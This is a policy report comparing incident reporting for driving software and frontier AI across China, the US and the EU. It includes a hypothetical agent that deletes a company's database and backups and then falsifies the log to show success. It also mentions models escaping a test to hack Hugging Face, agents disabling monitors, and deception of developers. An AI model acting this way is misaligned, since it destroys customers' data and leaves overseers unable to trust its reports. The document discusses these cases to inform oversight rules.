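Rewarding insiders who report wrongdoing is among the best-supported ways to reduce under-reporting, though most of the evidence concerns financial fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where the law often gives them a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 percent in other industries. Fraud may also be easier for staff to notice in health care, so the reward probably does not explain the whole difference.

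Congress created a similar reward for vehicle safety in 2015, after the ignition-switch scandal. The first payment, of more than $24 million, went to a former Hyundai engineer in 2021, about five years after he had reported engine defects. An employee who expects to lose their job for speaking up may not be able to wait that long.

Publicity can also prevent safety violations. The American workplace-safety agency began issuing press releases about large fines in 2009, and *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared fines just above and just below the cutoff for a release. One press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have. This doesn't show that publicity makes companies report their own faults sooner.

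The effect of liability is harder to isolate because every carmaker in the United States faces it. At GM, the Meltons' lawsuit uncovered the faulty switch, but the risk of other lawsuits gave employees a reason to write vaguely.

### Remedies and the ways around them

Most of these studies measure under-reporting within one country, so they cannot show whether it is worse in state-coordinated or decentralized systems. The Covid-19 studies compare countries, but by political regime rather than by how much the state directs technology. They also concern pandemic deaths, which every government had a reason to play down, whereas a battery fault at one company might not embarrass anyone in government.

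The evidence is more useful for choosing remedies, because several studies measured reporting with and without a particular change.

| Remedy | Where | Effect | How people got around it, or what remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic readings | China, air pollution | Reported pollution rose 35% | Blocked samplers and contracts for monitoring firms |
| Direct reporting by hospitals | China, infectious disease | Failed in Wuhan in December 2019 | Hospitals deferred to local officials |
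| Checks against satellites | China, United States | Revealed false or missing readings | Satellites are less precise and can't show intent |
| Rewards for employees | United States, health-care fraud | Employees exposed 41% of cases, against 14% elsewhere | Little evidence yet on product safety |
| Access to internal evidence through lawsuits | United States, ignition switch | Exposed a changed part that GM had missed | Came after many deaths and ended in a confidential settlement |

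The remedies that reduced under-reporting either gave outsiders a record that the officials or companies responsible did not control, or paid insiders to reveal one. They worked less well when those officials or companies could still influence the record-keeper. China's national vehicle-data platform has a similar weakness because the readings pass through the manufacturer before reaching the government.

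Some of these gaps would be easy to narrow. The Chinese government could have barred its six monitoring firms from taking other contracts in the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues found no public explanation of why it didn't, but they suspect a ban might have made the firms less willing to bid.

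## How have failures of driving software been handled?

Cars that partly or fully drive themselves record much of what happens before a crash, so their failures should be easier to explain than a battery fire that destroyed the evidence of its cause. But the manufacturer usually holds the records, and it has the most to lose if they show a fault in its software.

Two kinds of driving software are in public use in both China and the United States, and both use AI to recognize the road and the objects on it. Driver assistance, or Level 2, steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Driverless software, or Level 4, drives without anyone in the car having to supervise, but only in set areas and conditions. In 2026, 70 percent of new passenger cars in China had driver assistance, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements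 for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*. More than 30 percent had an advanced version that follows a planned route.

After a crash, a carmaker can blame the supervising driver for not catching the software's mistake. A robotaxi company has no driver to blame.

### The Xiaomi crash near Tongling

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in eastern China, and caught fire. The three university students inside died. Roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic into an opposite lane. Xu (2025), in *Xiaomi's fatal electric car accident sparks online discussions*, and KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* give the sequence from Xiaomi's data:

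1. At 10:27 p.m., the car was traveling at 116 km/h with its highway assistance on. The software later warned the driver to hold the wheel.
2. At 10:44, it detected an obstacle, issued a warning and began to slow down.
3. Within about a second, the driver took over. She steered 22 degrees to the left and pressed the brake to 31 percent, about half of what hard braking needs.
4. The car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h.

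Depending on how the data are read, the warning came two to four seconds before the impact. At 116 km/h, a car covers about 32 meters a second, and a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 100 meters to stop. Four seconds of warning would therefore have left enough room to stop (about 129 meters), but two seconds would not (about 64 meters).

Engineers told KrASIA that camera-based systems like the SU7's become much less reliable beyond 60 meters. The standard model had no lidar, a laser sensor that is better at spotting stationary objects early. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, apparently did not engage, and Xiaomi had warned in the manual that the car might not detect construction materials. The engineers said that systems across the industry were known to struggle with stationary obstacles, so other carmakers had good reason to study this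 crash.

#### What became public

Xiaomi published part of its data three days after the crash. Its statement gave no details of deaths or injuries (Lew, 2025, *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash*). The company said it had given the driving data to the police on 31 March (Shen, *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*). It also said it had not been able to examine the car, so it could not tell whether the doors would have opened. One victim's family objected that nobody could have reacted in the two seconds between taking control and hitting the barrier.

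Tongling's authorities set up a special investigation team, but they do not appear to have published a full report. The most detailed public account of the software's behavior therefore came from the company that made it.

Chinese authorities have published more about some other crashes. On 2 October 2025, a Changan Qiyuan A07 using driver assistance hit a truck parked illegally in the fast lane of an unlit expressway in Jiangxi province, killing three people. The local emergency management bureau's report, which drew on the car's data recorder, found that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for 13 seconds and that neither the driver nor the software had braked effectively, according to Internet Info Agency's *Changan Qiyuan A07 Fatal Highway Crash* (2026). The bureau still named only the two drivers as directly responsible. Changan said the system might miss obstacles in poor light,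 which raises the question of whether it should have been available on that road at night.

The law may explain why Tongling published less. In Dongguan, a city team used China's work-safety law to investigate a crash that killed one person, because the crash involved a ride-hailing car and a freight truck. *东莞滨海湾广深沿江高速公路“1·22”一般道路交通事故调查报告* (2026) covers both vehicles' speeds, brake tests, and the safety records of the companies behind them. The SU7 was a private car, so officials may not have had the same duty to investigate and publish.

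There is no clear evidence that censors restricted discussion of the Tongling crash, though they may have removed individual posts. State media reported the families' complaints within days. In September, a hashtag about Xiaomi's recall drew more than 70 million views, according to AFP's *China's Xiaomi to remotely fix assisted driving flaw in 110,000 SU7 cars* (2025). This was much more openness than the propaganda department wanted after Wenzhou, perhaps because the Tongling crash embarrassed a private company instead of a ministry.

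### China's rules for driver assistance

Eighteen days after the crash, the industry ministry summoned about 60 carmaker representatives. It told them to stop overstating what driver assistance could do and to standardize their software updates, according to minutes described in Caixin's *State Reins In ‘Autonomous’ Driving Hype After Deadly Crash* (2025). The ministry and the market regulator later proposed a joint notice that would add details of driver assistance and update functions to the approval process for new cars.

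On 17 September the ministry published a draft safety standard, and two days later the market regulator announced that Xiaomi would recall 116,887 SU7s. The regulator said the software did not adequately recognize, warn of or handle certain "extreme and special scenarios", according to *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* (Wu, 2025). A rival couldn't learn from that wording which obstacles the software missed or how Xiaomi fixed it. The recall covered cars built until 30 August, so Xiaomi kept making cars with the defect for five months after the crash.

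Xiaomi delivered the correction in an over-the-air update. Since 2020, the regulator has required carmakers to register such fixes as recalls, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi Recalls 117,000 SU7 EVs in China Over Driver-Assistance Safety Risks* (2025). Registration puts the correction on record, unlike the unannounced updates that limited battery charging. But an update can't add a sensor, and Xiaomi made lidar standard only on the redesigned SU7 of March 2026, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi Revamps SU7 With Safety Upgrades After Fatal Crashes* (2026).

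#### What the draft standard tests

The official drafting notes show that work on the standard began in January 2024, before the Tongling crash, though the crash probably sped it up. Company representatives wrote the first complete draft together in April 2025, and 64 organizations later sent in 1,764 comments. The drafting meetings gave competitors a chance to share lessons, although outsiders cannot tell what they said about the crash.

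The draft includes a roadworks test that closely resembles the Tongling crash. A car with route-following assistance must avoid the barriers by changing lanes or braking, including emergency braking. It generally has to pass at the highest speed the driver can set. However, the car takes each track test only once, so software that fails to avoid the barriers one time in five would still have an 80 percent chance of passing. The draft does, though, also require at least 72 hours of driving on each type of road the system is designed for.

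Other rules cover inattentive drivers. The car must give a warning after a driver's hands have been off the wheel for five seconds, or ten if the driver is watching the road. It must give a stronger warning within another ten seconds and begin stopping within ten more. The Changan driver's hands were off the wheel for 13 seconds before the crash, so the car would have had to give a warning but not yet begin stopping. Avoiding the truck would still have depended on the driver reacting or the car detecting the truck.

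The ministry announced the final version of the standard on 2 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*). It also has rules on data recording and user training (Caixin, 2026, *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving*). Emergency braking will become compulsory on light vehicles a year later (SESEC, *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*). Xiaomi's competitors will therefore have to pass the new tests, but not until 21 months after the crash.

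### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, braked and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

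Cruise met several regulators the day after the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV the full video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the video for regulators, but poor internet connections had probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly. The staff had decided to let the video "speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging, which more than 100 employees already knew about. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

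Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It paid another $500,000 to settle a criminal case in which it admitted submitting a false report, and $112,500 to a California regulator.

These penalties were small for a business on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permits and the regulators' trust hurt Cruise much more, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. In the reporting model, Cruise's losses from concealing the dragging include this larger harm as well as the fines.

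Cruise recalled all 950 of its robotaxis in November 2023 and updated the software so that a car would stay still after a similar collision. An engineering firm's analysis, released with the Quinn Emanuel report, explained how the software had misjudged the impact. Competitors could read the analysis and test their own cars for the same mistake, but the recall did not require them to.

### The American crash-reporting order

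NHTSA could fine Cruise because of a standing order it had issued in June 2021. The order covers both driver-assistance systems and driverless cars, and requires companies to report certain crashes if the driving software was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The 30-second window matters because a driver who grabs the wheel at the last moment, as happened near Tongling, may switch the software off before the car hits anything.

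NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing, and they have to report minor driverless crashes only if the property damage likely exceeded $1,000. The longer deadline could make first reports more complete, but it would also have given Cruise four more days before it had to submit a written report.

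NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets, which list the company, the location, the road conditions and any injuries. Companies can ask the agency to withhold some details as confidential, including the description of what happened. In 2025, Waymo generally let the public read these descriptions, while Tesla withheld them for its robotaxis. The spreadsheets also do not give the number of miles each system has driven, so readers cannot use them to tell which is safest. A company whose cars automatically send crash data may look worse than one that learns of crashes only from customer complaints.

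The order also depends on companies reporting on time. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for submitting some reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection. China has no comparable public list of crashes, so nobody outside the government and the companies can look up how many similar crashes happened before the one near Tongling.

American courts can sometimes obtain evidence that the spreadsheets leave out. In 2019, a Tesla using driver assistance drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. The Washington Post reported that Tesla said it did not have key data from the crash, but an expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. In August 2025, more than six years after the crash, a jury found Tesla partly responsible and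 ordered it to pay about $243 million.

### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

China's largest known robotaxi failure happened in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped on the city's roads, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters (2026). One passenger told Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that his car had stopped on an elevated ring road. Police reported no injuries, but CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* cites a report linking at least three road accidents to the outage.

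Apollo Go had about 1,000 cars in Wuhan, so roughly one in ten stopped. That many cars are unlikely to have broken down independently on the same evening. They may have shared a software fault or lost a connection they all needed, but neither explanation has been officially confirmed.

In April the government responded by no longer issuing new permits for driverless cars, which kept every company from adding robotaxis or entering new cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. This also stopped Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide from expanding. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that local governments also had to strengthen their safety reviews.

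The industry-wide review ended in late June, and some cities began issuing permits again, but neither Baidu nor the government had publicly explained the outage by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Regulators may have explained it to the other companies in private. If they did not, Pony AI and WeRide had to look for a fault without knowing what it was.

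Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) compares Wuhan with a less dramatic outage in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a power failure turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo robotaxis stopped in the streets. Waymo explained three days later that its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

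This account came from Waymo, which had a reason to make the problem sound easy to fix. It was still useful to competitors, because any robotaxi company that relies on remote staff could check how many requests those staff could handle in a blackout.

### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus displays its red lights and stop sign, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video showed one of its cars driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had used cameras on its buses to count 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars.

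Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering about 3,000 cars in December. The district then recorded further violations, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation. As with GM's "final" repair for the Bolt, the public could see that the first correction had failed, in this case because cameras outside Waymo's control had recorded the violations. Without those cameras, Waymo might have been the only organization able to count the violations.

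### Explanations and fixes compared

| Failure | Who explained the cause | Correction | What rivals had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Law firm and engineers hired by Cruise, within four months | Update to 950 cars after about five weeks | Nothing |
| Xiaomi SU7, 2025 | Xiaomi, in part; no full official report known | Update to 116,887 cars after 174 days | Meet a national standard from 2027 |
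| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Waymo, in its recall filing | Update to about 3,000 cars, but violations continued | Nothing |
| Waymo, power failure, 2025 | Waymo, after three days | Software changes announced with the explanation | Nothing |
| Apollo Go, Wuhan, 2026 | Nobody in public by late July | Not public | Stop expanding during a safety review |

In both countries, the most detailed public explanations came from companies or their contractors. In the United States, however, regulators, lawyers and a school district had evidence that could contradict those explanations. Cruise commissioned its unusually frank report only after the DMV had accused it of failing to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

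China has done more than the United States to make competitors act after one company's software fails. It is also extending binding rules to cars with more automation, with a mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 that takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to AftermarketInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard*. At Level 3, the driver may stop supervising but must take over when the car signals. The United States has no federal test of whether a robotaxi will stay still with a person underneath it. Waymo could learn from the public record why Cruise's car had moved, but NHTSA did not require Waymo to prove that its own cars would not do the same.

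## What must AI developers report, and to whom?

Developers of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time and the systems built on them) have newer and narrower reporting duties than American carmakers do for driving software. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2025, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, since January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. China relies mainly on rules written for cybersecurity and online content.

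| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Near misses | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Serious harm to networks, data or services | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Provincial cyberspace office; sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure | No duty to publish reports | Not covered | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) |
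| China, generative AI measures | Illegal content or illegal use | None fixed | "Relevant" authorities | No duty to publish reports | Covered only for content | Depends on other laws |
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records requests | Only deception | $1 million per violation |
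| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public-records requests | Only deception | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Confidential | Mostly not covered | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
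| EU, Article 73, largely dormant until December 2027 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market authorities | Confidential | Mostly not covered | Set by each country |

China has the shortest reporting deadlines, and the EU has the largest fines. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million for violating Article 55 of the EU AI Act, but at most $1 million for a first violation in New York.

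### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or copies them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model must have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
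- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior do not count.

Only the last kind, which involves deception, can apply before anyone suffers harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that whether a developer has to report an event that has harmed no one therefore depends on the wording about deception.

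Under SB 53, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights until the theft has led to an injury or a catastrophe. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) explains that this is a problem because a developer can see the theft but may never learn of any harm, which would happen outside its systems. The paper recommends reporting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. SB 53's reporting requirements do not mention property damage. The paper quotes the law as including stolen weights that lead to property damage, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower section.

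In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, an omission that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

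#### What happens to a report

California's reporting form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not require an explanation of the cause or of any correction. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary containing only anonymous, aggregated information. A rival could learn, for example, that two models had deceived their developers but not how, so it would struggle to check its own models for the same behavior. NASA also removes names from its aviation reports, but it publishes descriptions of what happened.

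In the reporting model, confidentiality lowers the cost of reporting (R) because customers and investors don't see the report. But the developer gets no immunity, and the state may share the report with other agencies or the federal government. The penalty for concealment (C) is low. SB 53 allows fines only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

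The chance of getting caught (p) depends heavily on employees. SB 53 protects staff who manage these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. Unlike American health-care fraud law, SB 53 offers them no share of money the government recovers. The public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

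Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could reveal a danger before it causes harm, but the developer decides how to assess the risk.

#### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act copied California's definition of an incident. An earlier version had instead tied incidents to a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The change supports Ziosi's (2026) view in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices matter well beyond the state.

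New York and California differ mainly in how quickly developers must report. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot delay the deadline by keeping its internal inquiry open. California's 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when the period started.

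A new office in New York's financial regulator will receive the reports. In November 2026, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The financial regulator's office can share the reports with other government bodies, and the reports stay exempt from public-records requests. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sending them to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials spot a pattern across several developers, but the developers would not learn of it through this sharing alone.

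#### Illinois and Congress

Illinois passed a third state law, SB 315, in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might find an incident that the company failed to recognize or report, but the company's choice of auditor could matter as much as it did for China's air monitors.

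There is no equivalent federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials would no longer have to rely on a developer's own account. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

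California and New York each let a state agency accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own if the federal standard is at least as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports.

### China's binding rules and its guidance

China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They cover harm from software defects and human error as well as from attacks, so they can apply to an AI failure even though they don't mention AI. The rules sort incidents into four grades of severity, and network operators must report the top three. An incident reaches the third grade if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). After dealing with an incident, the operator has 30 days to submit a review of the causes, the response and the lessons.

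An operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. One that reports late or conceals the incident faces a heavier penalty. In the reporting model, this both lowers R and raises C, so it is a better design than punishing everyone more harshly. Its success depends largely on whether officials keep the promise of leniency after an embarrassing failure.

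China's binding rules specific to AI mostly concern content. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services to the public have had to stop illegal content, correct the model and report the content to the authorities. They must also report anyone who uses the service to break the law. China's definition of illegal content includes political material that would be legal in most democracies, so a chatbot that produces a banned political slogan could trigger a report. But an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) could disable a safety monitor without triggering one, provided it caused no serious harm.

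Chinese guidance covers dangerous behavior more broadly. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, includes loss of human control and help with making weapons among AI's risks. Emergency-response guidelines for generative AI services, also from 2025, advise companies on how to prepare for, grade and review incidents. Both documents are voluntary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists among China's recent measures the policy opinions on AI agents that the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued in May 2026.

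Planned safety standards could turn some of this advice into law if they are mandatory. A mandatory national standard binds companies directly, as the one for driver assistance will from 2027. Regulators may still use a recommended standard when deciding whether to approve a service, even though it isn't binding. The main recommended standard for generative AI lists 31 risks, most of them about content, such as discrimination or violations of people's rights.

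The Supreme People's Court added guidance on AI liability in an opinion of 7 September 2026. Such opinions guide judges in deciding disputes, but only legislation or an agency's rules can require developers to report incidents to a regulator. Clearer liability gives developers more reason to prevent harm, but it may also discourage them from keeping frank internal records, as the risk of lawsuits did at GM.

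### The EU's two duties

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The EU presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrections, to the EU's AI Office. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers.

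The Act sets no fixed deadline for these reports, but a voluntary code of practice does. Companies that sign it agree to report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The code counts the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity breach, so a signatory could have to tell the EU within five days about a theft that it would not have to report to California.

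Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It was due to take full effect on 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed the main high-risk rules in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to most stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The postponement did not formally include Article 73, but the article will have little effect until the rules defining high-risk systems apply. The EU did not postpone Article 55.

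Both articles use a definition of "serious incident" that normally requires actual harm: death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Reports under the two articles go to different bodies. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody in the EU has a duty to combine these reports or share them with the public. If a hiring tool failed because of a fault in its underlying model, a national authority could receive a report about the tool while the AI Office received one about the model.

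### An agent deletes a customer's database

Suppose a hotel-booking company uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to clean up its computer systems. The agent deletes the booking database and its backups, then edits the company's log to show that the job succeeded. The company loses $2 million and nobody is hurt.

In China, the loss of about 14 million yuan would be well above the reporting threshold. Because the damage was to its network, the booking company would have to notify the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. The AI developer's duty is less clear. Officials would probably hear about the deletion the same day, but if the booking company attributed it to a "software error", they might not learn that the agent had hidden its mistake.

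In California and New York, the developer would probably not have to report anything. The loss is far below $1 billion, nobody was injured, and the agent deceived the customer instead of the developer. If the agent had also deceived the developer's monitoring system, the developer would have to decide whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If so, it would have to report the incident within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York.

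In the EU, Article 73 would not apply, because tidying a booking system is not a high-risk use. Article 55 might apply if regulators considered the deletion of the database serious damage to property. A developer that had signed the code would then have 15 days to tell the AI Office. But a developer could reasonably argue that a $2 million loss was not serious enough, or that data is not property.

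China's speed here comes from a general cybersecurity rule, and other countries have such rules too. The EU's cybersecurity law requires companies in important sectors to send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. American banks must notify their regulators of major computer failures within 36 hours, and listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. The booking company's duty to report under any of these rules would depend on its industry, its size and the nature of the incident.

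Suppose that the agent tries to delete the database but lacks permission. It edits the log anyway, and an engineer notices. The company has lost nothing, so it would not have to report under China's cybersecurity rules, and the developer would not have to report under either EU article. The American laws would again apply only if the agent had deceived its developer and shown a higher catastrophic risk. Yet other customers could learn almost as much about the agent from this attempt as from the successful deletion, and they could restrict its permissions if they were warned.

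In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases, across ten test runs, of AI agents taking unauthorized action against real systems or people (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

### Reporting in other countries

The EU and California both require developers to report AI incidents, California since January 2026 under SB 53. Mengesha and colleagues list these two and New York, whose requirement begins in 2027, and conclude that no other jurisdiction had one as of May 2026. Their list omits China's requirement to report illegal AI content, unless "incident" means only a system failure. It also omits the US crash-reporting order for driving software.

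Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Only 22 percent of the AI provisions they found were in binding law. Reporting duties usually came from older regulations and fell on companies that use AI, much as China's cybersecurity rules would fall on the booking company.

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization with close ties to China's internet regulator, published a wider comparison in November 2026. It found that only about a quarter of 24 countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. About two-thirds had such arrangements for monitoring risks, so governments seem to have found it easier to set up a body to monitor risks than to make companies report them.

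The study's leaders included Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference. The companies listed as contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, so some AI developers took part in a study of how governments oversee them.

Researchers checked public documents for 130 items, such as whether a country had an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The check covered laws and institutions in place on 31 August 2026. They recorded "no" if they found no evidence, so the results may understate the arrangements in countries that publish less. They also excluded general cybersecurity rules that don't mention AI, so China's four-hour deadline would not have counted.

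To qualify as relatively stable, a country needed an official reporting channel, a formal duty to report, and at least one published record of officials handling an AI incident. About six of the 24 countries (a quarter) qualified. Only three of the 24 (France, Germany and Italy) belong to the EU, so roughly three others must have qualified through their own rules. This is further evidence that Mengesha and colleagues' list is too short.

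The figure is a weaker measure of near-miss coverage than the category's name suggests. Near-miss coverage was one of the six items the researchers checked in this category, and a country could get the highest grade without it.

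## What have AI developers disclosed about risks and failures?

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 AI models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety-test result to 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine of those results were available by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information, but no test result for the model itself.

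Late test results are a particular problem for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. If a test shows a month after release that a model helps people make weapons, the developer can fix the next version but can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

The count probably understates how much the companies disclose about their most capable models. It covers an average of 95 releases per company, so it must include many minor versions, each counted the same as a flagship model. It also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests.

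Companies may also have run tests they never published. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* shows that some results stay out of public view. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, released safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. Its tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but it reports most results without naming the models. A hospital choosing a chatbot could learn that some models were risky, but usually not which ones.

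SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, so its figure can't show whether American developers publish more. The figure also covers only test results, but developers can publish risk policies, which set out what they will do about dangerous models, and incident reports, which describe something that went wrong. A company may publish a long risk policy without disclosing any failures.

### How the companies score

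Two indexes grade American and Chinese developers by the same criteria. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives companies up to 100 points for disclosing information about such things as training data, computing power and the use of their models. The 2025 edition was the first to include Alibaba and DeepSeek. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. American companies were at both ends of the scale, with IBM scoring 95 and Elon Musk's xAI 14. The index measures openness rather than safety, so a company could earn points by accurately describing a dangerous model.

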